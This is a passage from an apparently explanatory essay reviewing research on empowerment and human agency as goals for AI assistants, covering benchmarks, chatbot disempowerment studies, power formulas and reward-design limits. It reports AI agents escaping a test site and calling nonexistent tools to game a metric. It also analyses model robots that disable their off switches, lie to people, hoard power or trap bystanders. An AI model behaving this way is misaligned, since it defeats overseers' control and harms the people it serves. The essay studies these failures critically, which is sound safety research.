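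To make the training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text was. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of 0.84, and all four have a probability of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest three pieces and stop. The programmer probably has a decision to make at the fourth.

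The mathematical connection to empowerment is loose. An action can't carry more information about the future than the uncertainty about the action, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment. The method has the assistant write such text on the assumption that the programmer will then reach the important decisions sooner, but it doesn't measure whether her later choices have more effect.

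In simulations on 554 programming problems, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer and Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems after this training, compared with 7.0% after the best alternative training, which taught the assistant to suggest pieces of a fixed length. The gain was smaller with Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant. That pair solved 21.8%, compared with 19.8% when the assistant was untrained and limited to ten tokens (short chunks of text), a difference within the likely error.

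Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen people said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

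The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. A comparison with an untrained model that made equally few and equally short suggestions would help separate the two explanations. Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred and kept, but not whether they solved more of the problem.

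Leaving predictable work to a machine seems right for boilerplate code, but much less attractive for other choices, such as voting. Suppose a woman has voted for the same party all her life, and a model can predict her vote with 99% confidence. Her ballot gives her 1 bit of empowerment on the 2005 definition, because she could vote either way, while her effective empowerment is at most 0.08 bits. An assistant that completes whatever is predictable would fill in her ballot, and it would almost always be correct. But the vote matters to her because it is hers and because she could change her mind.

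### Estimating empowerment from text

An assistant that works through websites or email needs a way to estimate empowerment when nobody can list the possible states. Counting states fails on text because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) convert each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compare predictions with and without the action, as Myers and colleagues do. In puzzles small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the exact values. When they reworded the descriptions in one puzzle, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

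Song and colleagues measured the empowerment of the AI agents themselves, to see whether it could test their ability without a list of tasks. In three of four kinds of web task, agents with higher empowerment earned higher rewards. An agent's empowerment also rose sharply when it entered a valid administrator password, so the measure might help people notice when a system gains access it shouldn't have.

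The measure's failures matter more to anyone who wants to use it as a target. One model left the test site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its score while it failed its tasks. In a customer service test, the smallest models called tools that didn't exist. Each invalid call produced a different error message, so their actions had varied and predictable effects, and they scored higher than better models. A person pressing random keys on a broken machine could look empowered for the same reason.

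### What chatbots do to their users' agency

None of these experiments shows how widely used chatbots affect their users' agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours derived from philosophical and scientific theories of agency. GPT-4.1 wrote and screened 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. For example, a reply loses seven points if it gives a full solution to a student who asked only for guidance.

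| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information before answering | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim that the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
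| Encourage learning | Helping a student to find the answer herself | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Newer models did do better on clarifying questions, with the latest models tested scoring between 62% and 81% while many older ones almost never asked.

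To check the grades, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the crowdworkers' average was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a typical crowdworker and the average of the others. Other language models' grades agreed with o3's more closely than the crowdworkers' did. The grading is therefore consistent across models, but the models may apply a standard of agency that many people don't share.

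Benchmark scores and empowerment can also move in opposite directions. If a lonely man asks a chatbot to be his companion and it agrees, he gains an option but the chatbot loses points. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that such relationships can lead to dependence, but acknowledge that others will disagree. They advise developers not to try to maximise the scores.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, covered 1.5 million real conversations with the company's Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. This definition does not depend on how many options a person has, so a prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his values is empowered, while a rich man is disempowered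 if a chatbot has convinced him that his family is spying on him.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over one personal decision after another. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this test is lenient because a rating of "moderate" is within one level of both "mild" and "severe".

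Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 a day. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. About 0.048% of conversations showed people adopting distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed them acting against their values. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because they count only people who revealed the harm in the same conversation. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

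In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Their share of the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. If people like conversations that weaken their agency, a chatbot trained on their immediate approval may learn to weaken it.

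### Why options are not welfare

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, though people care about some outcomes more than others. Suppose a person can set a lamp to any of 1,024 colours, and can lock or open the front door to control whether she stays inside. The lamp gives her 10 bits of empowerment and the door gives her 1, so a robot that maximises her empowerment and can provide only one of them would choose the lamp. We could correct this by counting all the places she can reach once she is outside, but then somebody has to decide which differences between places matter. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power counts the goals a person could reach, so somebody has to decide which goals to include instead.

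More options can also make people worse off. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be more useful in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. If we count turning everything down as an option, ten poor offers give 3.5 bits and one excellent offer gives 1 bit. Choosing also takes effort, so a patient who has to compare thirty treatments on the day of her diagnosis might reasonably wish for three. One reply is that options she has no time to examine aren't real options. Effective empowerment partly reflects this by ignoring what she never chooses, but it doesn't subtract anything for the worry of choosing.

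Other options are dangerous. Sturgeon and colleagues note that supporting someone's agency can do great harm if it gives that person the means to attack computer systems or spread disease. A designer can forbid particular kinds of help, but must base that rule on something other than the measure. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can also reduce what bystanders can do.

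People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might try to discourage them. A longer horizon doesn't clearly help, since a child limits what its parents can do for many years, and they may be glad of it anyway. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, so that an assistant keeps options open while it is unsure of a person's goal and helps with that goal once it is clear. This seems the most promising fix, but the assistant would again have to work out what people want.

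The hovering copilot shows that an assistant can keep someone's options open by stopping her from using them. It could also do so by withholding advice. Suppose a patient is equally likely to choose either of two drugs, and the assistant knows that one is much better. If it tells her, she will certainly take that one, and the effective empowerment of her choice falls from 1 bit to zero. If it says nothing, the figure stays at 1 bit, but she has an even chance of taking the worse drug. Under the 2005 definition, the advice leaves her empowerment unchanged because she could still take either drug. Myers and colleagues mention the related danger that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could raise its score without helping anyone.

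A measure of agency would need to count a person's understanding as well as their options. Sharma and colleagues' definition does this by including accurate beliefs, but it requires someone to judge which beliefs are accurate and which values are really the user's.

### Whether empowerment is safe to maximise

Mitelut and colleagues argue in their 2024 position paper on agency preservation that a system that only follows people's intentions can erode their agency. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write his messages to his sister, and each one says what he wants to say. Three years later, he can't write to her without it. Each message followed his intentions, but he may never have intended to become dependent on the chatbot.

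Sharma and colleagues would not automatically count this as a loss. They compare such cases to sailors who stop navigating by the stars because they have GPS, and consider a lost skill disempowering only if people need it to see clearly or to act on their values. Writing to a sister is arguably such a skill. The man's empowerment would not fall while the chatbot works, since he can still send any message he likes. It would fall only if the calculation included futures in which the chatbot is unavailable or its owner has changed what it will write.

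People on alignment forums disagree about how far to take empowerment as a goal for much more capable systems. In a 2022 post on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that empowerment could be almost all we need. Whatever people want in the long run, they will usually need to be alive, free and well supplied to get it, so a machine could protect those things without understanding human values in detail. This is a good argument for including empowerment in the target but a weaker one for maximising it, because people want power partly so that they can trade it for other things, such as children, early retirement or a risky expedition. A machine that only increased their power would have a reason to oppose such choices.

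Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general, and they consider their method safe from this because it aims to increase the human's empowerment instead. That distinction is reasonable for a code editor, but a more capable assistant might still seek money, computers and access because they would help it give the person it serves more options. We can learn little about this danger from the experiments so far, because their assistants had almost no power to gain.

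## Measuring the power of many people at once

Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat with eight settings. Each has 3 bits of empowerment, because each can choose any of eight temperatures if the other doesn't touch the dial. Adding their scores gives 6 bits, or 64 possible results, but the room has only eight possible temperatures. Some options also reduce other people's options. A landlord who can change the locks has one more option than a landlord who can't, but if he uses it, his tenants may lose every option they had inside the house.

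A system that serves many people can't just add up their individual scores. It has to detect when one person's gain reduces another's options, and someone has to decide which of these trade-offs it may make.

### A bystander in a hallway

Earlier experiments on assistance through empowerment mostly had one assistant helping one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; since retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) added a bystander. In its small grid worlds, a simulated user starts in a corner behind boxes, while the bystander can move around. Each earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some grids must pick up a key first. Both can stand on the goal square at once, so one can succeed without the other failing. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal and learns by trial and error to raise the user's empowerment.

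In one grid, the assistant learned to push a box sideways to free the user, which blocked a narrow hallway and trapped the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward did not depend on the bystander.

The bystander lost influence in all four example grids. One assistant could push and pull boxes, one could only push them, and one could move any box without being in the grid. The last could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so increasingly often during training. The results held for four measures of the user's options, including the spread of final positions that Du and colleagues used.

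Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. This shows that the harm hardly depends on what people want. It doesn't show that the harm would be common in real buildings, because all 110 versions kept the same walls, which Yang and colleagues had designed by hand to include a bottleneck.

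One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who the assistant is for. A nurse might accept a slower robot if it doesn't trap patients in corridors, but someone who bought a robot for her own home might not.

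A plain sum of people's power gives the bystander only limited protection, because the assistant could still take 1 bit from the bystander if this gave the user 2. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

### One person's power, counted in goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace the plain sum with a formula that protects people who have little power. They extend their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They list conditions, called axioms, that a good measure should meet, and prove which formulas meet them.

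Heitzig and Potham start from goals, where a goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the chance that the person would reach it if she wanted to, given how people behave and what the robot will do. It multiplies this chance by a discount γₕ, slightly below 1, for every step she has to wait. If a patient has an 80% chance of getting to the garden in two steps and γₕ is 0.99, her capability *C* for that goal is 0.8 × 0.99² = 0.78. Several formulas satisfy the axioms for this level, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

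Her power in bits, which is the goal-attainment power introduced earlier, combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + …)

The reliability parameter ζ has to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which means each capability is squared before they are added up. If a person can choose between two outcomes with certainty, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, her capability for each outcome is 0.5. The sum is then 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives her 0 bits.

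The axioms constrain this formula much more tightly than the one for capability. Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase her power, so ζ must be above 1. Delaying all her goals equally must not change which of two situations gives her more power, which determines the exponent. The logarithm comes from requiring that her total power across two unrelated parts of life be the sum of her power in each.

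An outcome that she can't change at all is worth 0 bits, but two outcomes that each happen half the time whatever she does are worth log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1. So the formula ranks a fixed fate above a random one. (The general definition also counts at least one goal that she has already attained. This keeps her score from falling below zero but doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher.)

The axioms don't determine the list of goals. Every possible state has to belong to at least one goal, but the list can otherwise divide up the world in any way. A street of restaurants adds little to a person's power if "eat out" is one goal, but a great deal if each dish is a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest that each state in the robot's model of the world could count as one goal. The lamp with 1,024 colours then has a large effect again, unless whoever builds the model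 leaves out its colours.

### From one person to everyone

The next formula combines the powers of everyone alive at one moment:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

The parameter ξ sets how much the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with powers of 3 bits and 1 bit give *P* = −log₂(0.125 + 0.5) = 0.68, while two people with 2 bits each give *P* = −log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = 1. A plain sum would be 4 in both cases. If the stronger person's power rose from 3 bits to 300 while the weaker person stayed at 1 bit, *P* would rise from 0.68 to almost exactly 1, which is its upper limit as long as the weaker person has 1 bit.

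The axioms behind this include treating everyone alike, counting a transfer of power from a stronger to a weaker person as an improvement, and ignoring an extra person whose power is infinite. They require ξ to be greater than zero but don't fix its value, which has large effects. With ξ = 1 and two people at 1 bit each, no amount of power the robot gives one person can make up for taking away the other's last choice. The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1 for this reason and links it to the idea of minimal individual rights.

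This protection fails with two beneficiaries. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and the robot can reduce one to 0 bits and raise the other two to 3. The terms inside the logarithm add up to 1.5 before the change and 1.25 after it, so *P* rises and the robot should make the change. Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last bit is safe against *k* beneficiaries if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it among 8 billion people with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 33. The score would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person in the world, and the robot would ignore large gains for everyone else.

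Each additional person also lowers the formula's score. Two people with 2 bits each score 1, but three people with 2 bits each score only 0.42. This happens because adding someone with infinite power leaves the score unchanged, so adding anyone with less power must lower it. The set of people is fixed in Heitzig and Potham's models, so someone who dies stays in the sum as a person with no power. A system that dropped the dead from its calculations would score higher with fewer people. This problem of population ethics arises with only three people, although Heitzig and Potham expect such problems "in very large contexts".

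### Time, uncertainty and choice

A last formula combines *P* over future moments and over the different ways things could turn out:

*L* = −log₂ of the expected value of (2^(−η*P*₀) + γᵣ2^(−η*P*₁) + γᵣ²2^(−η*P*₂) + …)^ρ

*P*₀ is the score now, *P*₁ the score one step later, and so on. The discount γᵣ gives less weight to later moments. The robot favours steady, predictable power. Suppose η and ρ are both 1 and we ignore the discount. A steady score of 1 at two moments gives *L* = 0, while a score of 2 followed by 0 gives −0.32. For a single moment, a certain score of 1 gives 1, while a coin toss between 2 and 0 gives 0.68.

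That preference is partly a choice, because the axioms for time and uncertainty also permit formulas that are indifferent to swings and risks, or that favour them. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious versions because of the incentives those versions give the robot.

The formula combines power across people at each moment and then across time, and this order is also a choice. Suppose two sisters look after their father, and whoever is on duty has very little freedom. Because the formula treats people alike at each moment, it gives the same result whether the sisters take turns or one of them does it for life. An appendix offers an alternative that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime and can distinguish these cases.

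Finally, the robot picks each action with probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ*Q*), where *Q* is the long-term power expected after that action. This soft maximisation makes the best-scoring action the most likely, but not certain. With βᵣ = 5, a robot choosing between the equal and unequal splits above, which score 1 and 0.68, picks the equal one about 75% of the time.

| Parameter | Limits | Effect of a larger value |
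|---|---|---|
| γₕ | Between 0 and 1 | Gives more weight to goals that take longer to reach |
| ζ | Above 1 | Favours reliable options over numerous ones |
| ξ | Above 0 | Protects the least powerful more |
| γᵣ | Between 0 and 1 | Gives more weight to power in the future |
| η | Above 0 by choice | Favours steady power over time |
| ρ | Above 0 by choice | Favours predictable power |
| βᵣ | Above 0 | Makes the best-scoring action more likely |

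Heitzig and Potham accurately describe their approach as partly axiomatic. The axioms greatly narrow the choice of formulas, but the seven numbers in the table and the list of goals still determine whose power the robot increases and at whose expense.

### What the robot would do for one person

Heitzig and Potham prove four results about how such a robot would behave, all in toy models with a single human. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. If her precision is β, she picks the option she wants out of *k* with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1). The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

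| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 |

A robot that maximised empowerment as defined in 2005 would offer as many options as it could, so limiting the menu is an improvement. But few people would call the recommended menu good, because the person choosing gets the wrong thing almost half the time. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the menu to about ten options and raises the person's success rate to 69%.

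The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose she orders one of two actions, presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If her answers disagree, the process starts again. Her capability for getting what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. (The 2025 paper said it would ask twice, because its formula didn't discount the time that the first round takes.) The proof assumes a robot that cares only about her present power. According to the 2025 paper, a robot that also values her later power would ask more often, because she keeps the choice for as long as it waits. Such a robot therefore has a reason to delay acting, apart from checking what she wants.

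Another result is that the robot commits to responding to people predictably. In an example from the 2025 paper, the robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, she can only guess, and her power is −1 bit. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, and she never makes mistakes, her power is 1 bit. The general proof assumes a perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the best-scoring action.

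The same example also shows a drawback, because the robot can sometimes score higher by deciding for her. If it ignores the buttons and does A, her power is 0 bits. Labelled buttons beat this only if 2*p*² is greater than 1, where *p* is her chance of pressing the right one, so *p* has to be above 71%. If someone with dementia is right only 65% of the time, the robot scores higher by making the choice itself. This happens because the measure favours reliability, so a choice that often goes wrong scores lower than no choice.

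### The pause and destroy buttons

In the fourth result, a robot has two off switches, a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either one. Each working button adds to the person's power because she might want to use it. But she can reach fewer goals without the robot's help, and destroying it makes that loss permanent. For most values of the parameters, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

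The robot also disables the pause button if it is useful enough or expects her to pause it often enough. Suppose she can effectively reach 100 goals while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused. The robot then leaves the pause button on only if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in eleven. If she could reach only 50 goals while it is paused, the limit from the same equations would be about one step in a hundred.

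The 2025 paper made this seem much rarer. In its example, a person has 100 reachable goals and a 1% chance per step of using each button, and the robot disables both buttons only if she can reach about one goal without the robot. With the same numbers, the equations in the 2026 paper put that threshold at about 49. Both papers imply that the robot leaves the destroy button on only if it expects her to use it very rarely. If the chance is 0.1% per step, the robot leaves that button on only if she can also reach about 92 of her 100 goals without the robot.

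The robot disables the buttons to preserve her power, and in the model this does help her. But a robot that overestimates its own usefulness would also disable them, and she needs the button most when the robot is wrong in this way. People also become easier to override as they depend more on the robot. One suggestion, in an appendix, is to reduce this dependence by having the robot plan as if it might stop working at any step.

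### Predictions without a general proof

In 2026, Heitzig and Potham presented their other predictions as hypotheses, without formal analysis, although the 2025 paper had worked through small examples of several of them.

The robot will usually share resources evenly. If each unit of money gives either of two people 1 bit, an equal split scores highest, as in the example with 2 bits each. But if returns increase steeply, such as when a person's power is the square of her share of the resource, the robot gives everything to one person. A rule that always split things evenly would be worse, because half a wheelchair is no use to anyone, but the formula doesn't determine who should get the wheelchair.

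The robot would also be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves. In an example from 2025, the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If she has 100 reachable goals and γᵣ is 0.99, it provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million per step. This seems right for someone in a passing crisis. But the calculation includes only her options and the chance that she gives them up, so the robot would treat her the same way if she were a patient who had considered assisted dying for a year.

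More troublingly, the robot might mislead people about each other. Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch. If neither clears it, each has a one in six chance of saving his crop. If only one clears it, his neighbour's crop is safe, but his own chance is one in three because of the time he loses. If both clear it, each has a three in four chance. Each farmer clears the ditch only if he expects the other not to, so when their beliefs are correct, one clears it and the other doesn't. If the robot convinces each that the other won't clear it, both do. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises *P* from −3.3 to −1.8, which gives the robot a reason to lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot believes. This would discourage the lie, but it adds a value from outside the measure.

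The robot may also end up with more power than the people it serves. In another example, people gain power with every box of switches the robot opens, but the robot gains more because most of the switches have labels only a robot can read. It hands over the ones people can read and keeps the rest, because passing on switches they can't use would delay the next box.

The only experiment so far is much simpler. A robot in a small grid had to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way of a person whose goal it didn't know. It learned to do this in all five training runs, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and βᵣ = 5. This shows that the measure can produce useful help, but the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't test how the robot treats people whose interests conflict. The 2026 paper adds no experiments.

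### Power that nobody has alone

Adding up individual powers can count too much, as in the thermostat example, but it can also miss power that people have only as a group. Suppose a town of 101 people votes on whether to build a clinic or a bus line. If each of the other 100 people is equally likely to vote either way, one voter's preferred option wins about 54% of the time. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, her power over the result is log₂(2 × 0.54²) = −0.78 bits. If a machine always builds the clinic without a vote, her power is 0 bits.

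The same is true for every other voter, so the robot would score higher by abolishing the vote. A smaller ζ doesn't solve this, because any value above 1 gives the same ranking once the electorate is large enough. Yet the town as a whole would lose its choice between the two options, which is 1 bit of power. A designer could add "the town decided by vote" to the list of goals, but it would be one goal among a great many.

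*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose collective power without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people have fewer ways to pressure them. Each decision to replace people can make sense for whoever makes it, since a company that keeps its human workers may lose to one that doesn't. Losses in one area can also spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

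Suppose a thousand miners can stop a mine by striking together, although none of them can stop it alone. The owner then replaces them with machines and gives each miner a generous pension. Every miner can now travel, study or start a business, so every individual score rises. But the miners can no longer stop the mine, and their pensions depend on the owner's goodwill. Heitzig and Potham's formula includes future outcomes, so it would count the danger to the pensions if the robot's model predicted it. It wouldn't count the loss of the power to stop the mine, because no single miner ever had that power.

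Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about how institutions work, but nobody has measured the effect they describe. People can also keep legal rights and votes after their labour stops being needed, as pensioners do, though pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less democratic, which fits the argument, but political scientists disagree about how far oil is responsible.

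In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure the power of every group to reach shared goals and combine those scores. The town's vote and the miners' strike would then count as power. This would be very hard to calculate, since even 30 people form more than a billion possible groups. Groups can also use their power against their neighbours, as the seven church members did when they voted to keep three others from trading. A measure meant to protect group power would need some way to treat them differently from the miners. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't yet studied people's ability to affect each other's power.

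## Turning either target into a reward function

Suppose a town has agreed on a rule for combining its residents' wishes, or on a way to measure their power that includes what they can do as a group. An engineer who wants to train a system on either one still has to express it as a reward function. In standard reinforcement learning, the system gets one number at each step. This reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and the system's action, not on what happened earlier. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later steps slightly less.

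Many goals, such as winning at chess or filling a warehouse with bottles, fit this format easily, but goals that involve fairness between people or what people are able to do often don't.

### A coin toss and a weekend

Suppose a robot has one free afternoon and can help either Ann or Bob, but not both. They need help equally, so the fair choice is to toss a coin. If the reward is *x* for helping Ann and *y* for helping Bob, the expected reward from tossing a fair coin is (*x* + *y*)/2. This average is never larger than both *x* and *y*, so the coin toss can earn the highest expected reward only if *x* and *y* are equal. But then always helping Ann earns just as much, and the robot has no reason to toss the coin.

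A small estimation error would also break the tie. If the engineer estimates the rewards from data and gets 1.00 for Ann and 1.01 for Bob, a robot that maximises reward will help Bob every afternoon.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that similar problems arise even when nothing is random. In a case with the same structure as one of its examples, a robot helps one person on Saturday and one on Sunday, and it should help Ann and Bob once each, in either order. If both fair schedules earn the highest possible total reward, helping Ann on Saturday must earn the same as helping Bob on Saturday, because otherwise the robot could improve one of the schedules by changing only whom it helps that day. The same is true of Sunday. Helping Ann on both days therefore also earns the highest total. Another of the paper's examples is a robot that should always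 move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 randomly chosen tasks, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions, and nearly every batch included tasks that no Markov reward could express. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

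In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer can always choose a reward function that makes one fixed policy the best, as long as that policy involves no chance. But she must already know the right policy, and real systems rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment. The reward function should therefore also rank imperfect policies correctly, which is much harder.

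Skalse and Abate prove that when a system has several rewards, such as one for Ann and one for Bob, a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This extends Harsanyi's theorem to reinforcement learning. Suppose a rule scores each policy by the expected reward of whoever does worse. It gives 0.5 to tossing a coin to decide whom to help, and zero to always helping Ann. This rule isn't a weighted sum, so no single reward can reproduce its ranking unless the same person always does worse. The same problem affects a rule that guarantees Ann a minimum before it does anything for Bob, and most other ways of protecting a minority from being outweighed by the majority's gains.

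Caution is also difficult to express. A designer might prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this preference by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point matters less. Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward can produce these curved totals for every possible course of events, at least with the discounts engineers normally use. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the system has already gained, which a Markov reward ignores.

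### Rewarding what people could do

Agency adds another difficulty, because it concerns what people could do as well as what they do. Suppose a resident of a care home should always be able to leave. Giving the system a point whenever she goes out would reward it for pushing her through the door. An engineer could instead list the rooms from which she can reach the exit and give a point whenever she is in one of them, but the list would be wrong once someone locked a corridor.

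Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. They prove that an ordinary reward can match a modal task in any one known environment, but that no single ordinary reward can match it in every environment unless the part about what is possible makes no real difference. A designer can avoid this limit by having the system work out what is possible from a model of the world, as Heitzig and Potham do, but the reward is then only as accurate as the model.

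Adding up the scores from each step causes a different problem, because later gains can make up for earlier losses. *Reward Function Design*, an online essay about how to reward future AI systems, points out that "the humans will remain in control" can't be reduced to a ranking of end states. A system could take control from people and give it back much later. Scoring every step discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

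For example, the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's objective gives each step a penalty of 2^(−power), with power measured in bits. Suppose the discount is 0.99 per step. If a person keeps 2 bits of power forever, the total penalty is 0.25/0.01 = 25. If the system cuts her to 0 bits for ten steps and then keeps her at 3 bits, the total is about 20.9, so a system minimizing the total would take her power away for a while. A designer who considers this impermissible, whatever she gains later, needs a separate rule against it.

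### What the remedies cost

The engineer can keep Ann's and Bob's rewards separate and train the robot on a rule for combining their totals. Researchers have built algorithms for several such rules, and Skalse and Abate sketch a general method for rules that change smoothly. The system estimates how a small change in its policy would affect each person's total, then adjusts the policy to raise the combined score. This is practical for two people, but for a whole country the system would need to group people or use estimates, and somebody would still have to choose the rule.

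The engineer can solve the weekend problem by including whom the robot helped on Saturday in its description of the situation, then giving it 1 point on Sunday for helping the other person. Both fair schedules then score 1 and both unfair ones score 0. But Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on history become much harder to learn as the history grows. Thirty days of choosing between Ann and Bob can produce more than a billion histories. A tally of how often Ann has had help has only 31 possible values, but the engineer has to know in advance that the tally is what matters.

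Adding a coin toss solves the problem of the single afternoon. Someone else tosses the coin, and the robot earns 1 point for helping Ann on heads or Bob on tails, so only the fair policy earns the highest reward. But the robot has learned to follow the result of a coin toss, and the engineer had to work out that fair procedure herself.

Heitzig and Potham's robot would also be equally likely to help Ann or Bob, since soft maximisation gives equally good actions equal probability. If an error made helping Bob look better by 0.01 bits, a robot with βᵣ = 5 would help him about 51% of the time instead of always. But it would also sometimes pick a worse action when nobody benefits from the randomness.

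An objective that isn't a sum can express more kinds of caution, but it is harder to compute. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score is simple to calculate step by step only when ρ, their parameter for caution about uncertainty, equals 1. With any other value, the robot can't work out a situation's score from the scores of the situations that could follow it, so it has to consider whole possible futures.

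With these remedies, most of the problems of form look solvable, at least in small cases. It is harder to decide whose judgement the reward should represent when the system can change that judgement.

### Whose wishes, and when

Konya and colleagues define a person's will at a particular time, so a reward based on the Will matrix has to specify which moment's will counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice with a model in which a person's state of mind determines how they judge each of the system's actions, and those actions can change their state of mind.

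In one of their examples, a recommender system can show a man conspiracy videos. He rates this at −100 as a sceptic and +100 as a believer. Watching a video makes him a believer, and he returns to scepticism if the system leaves him alone. To keep the sums simple, suppose that leaving him alone always scores zero and that the system plans five days ahead. He starts as a sceptic.

| Whose judgement counts | Total if he sees a video every day | What the system does |
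|---|---|---|
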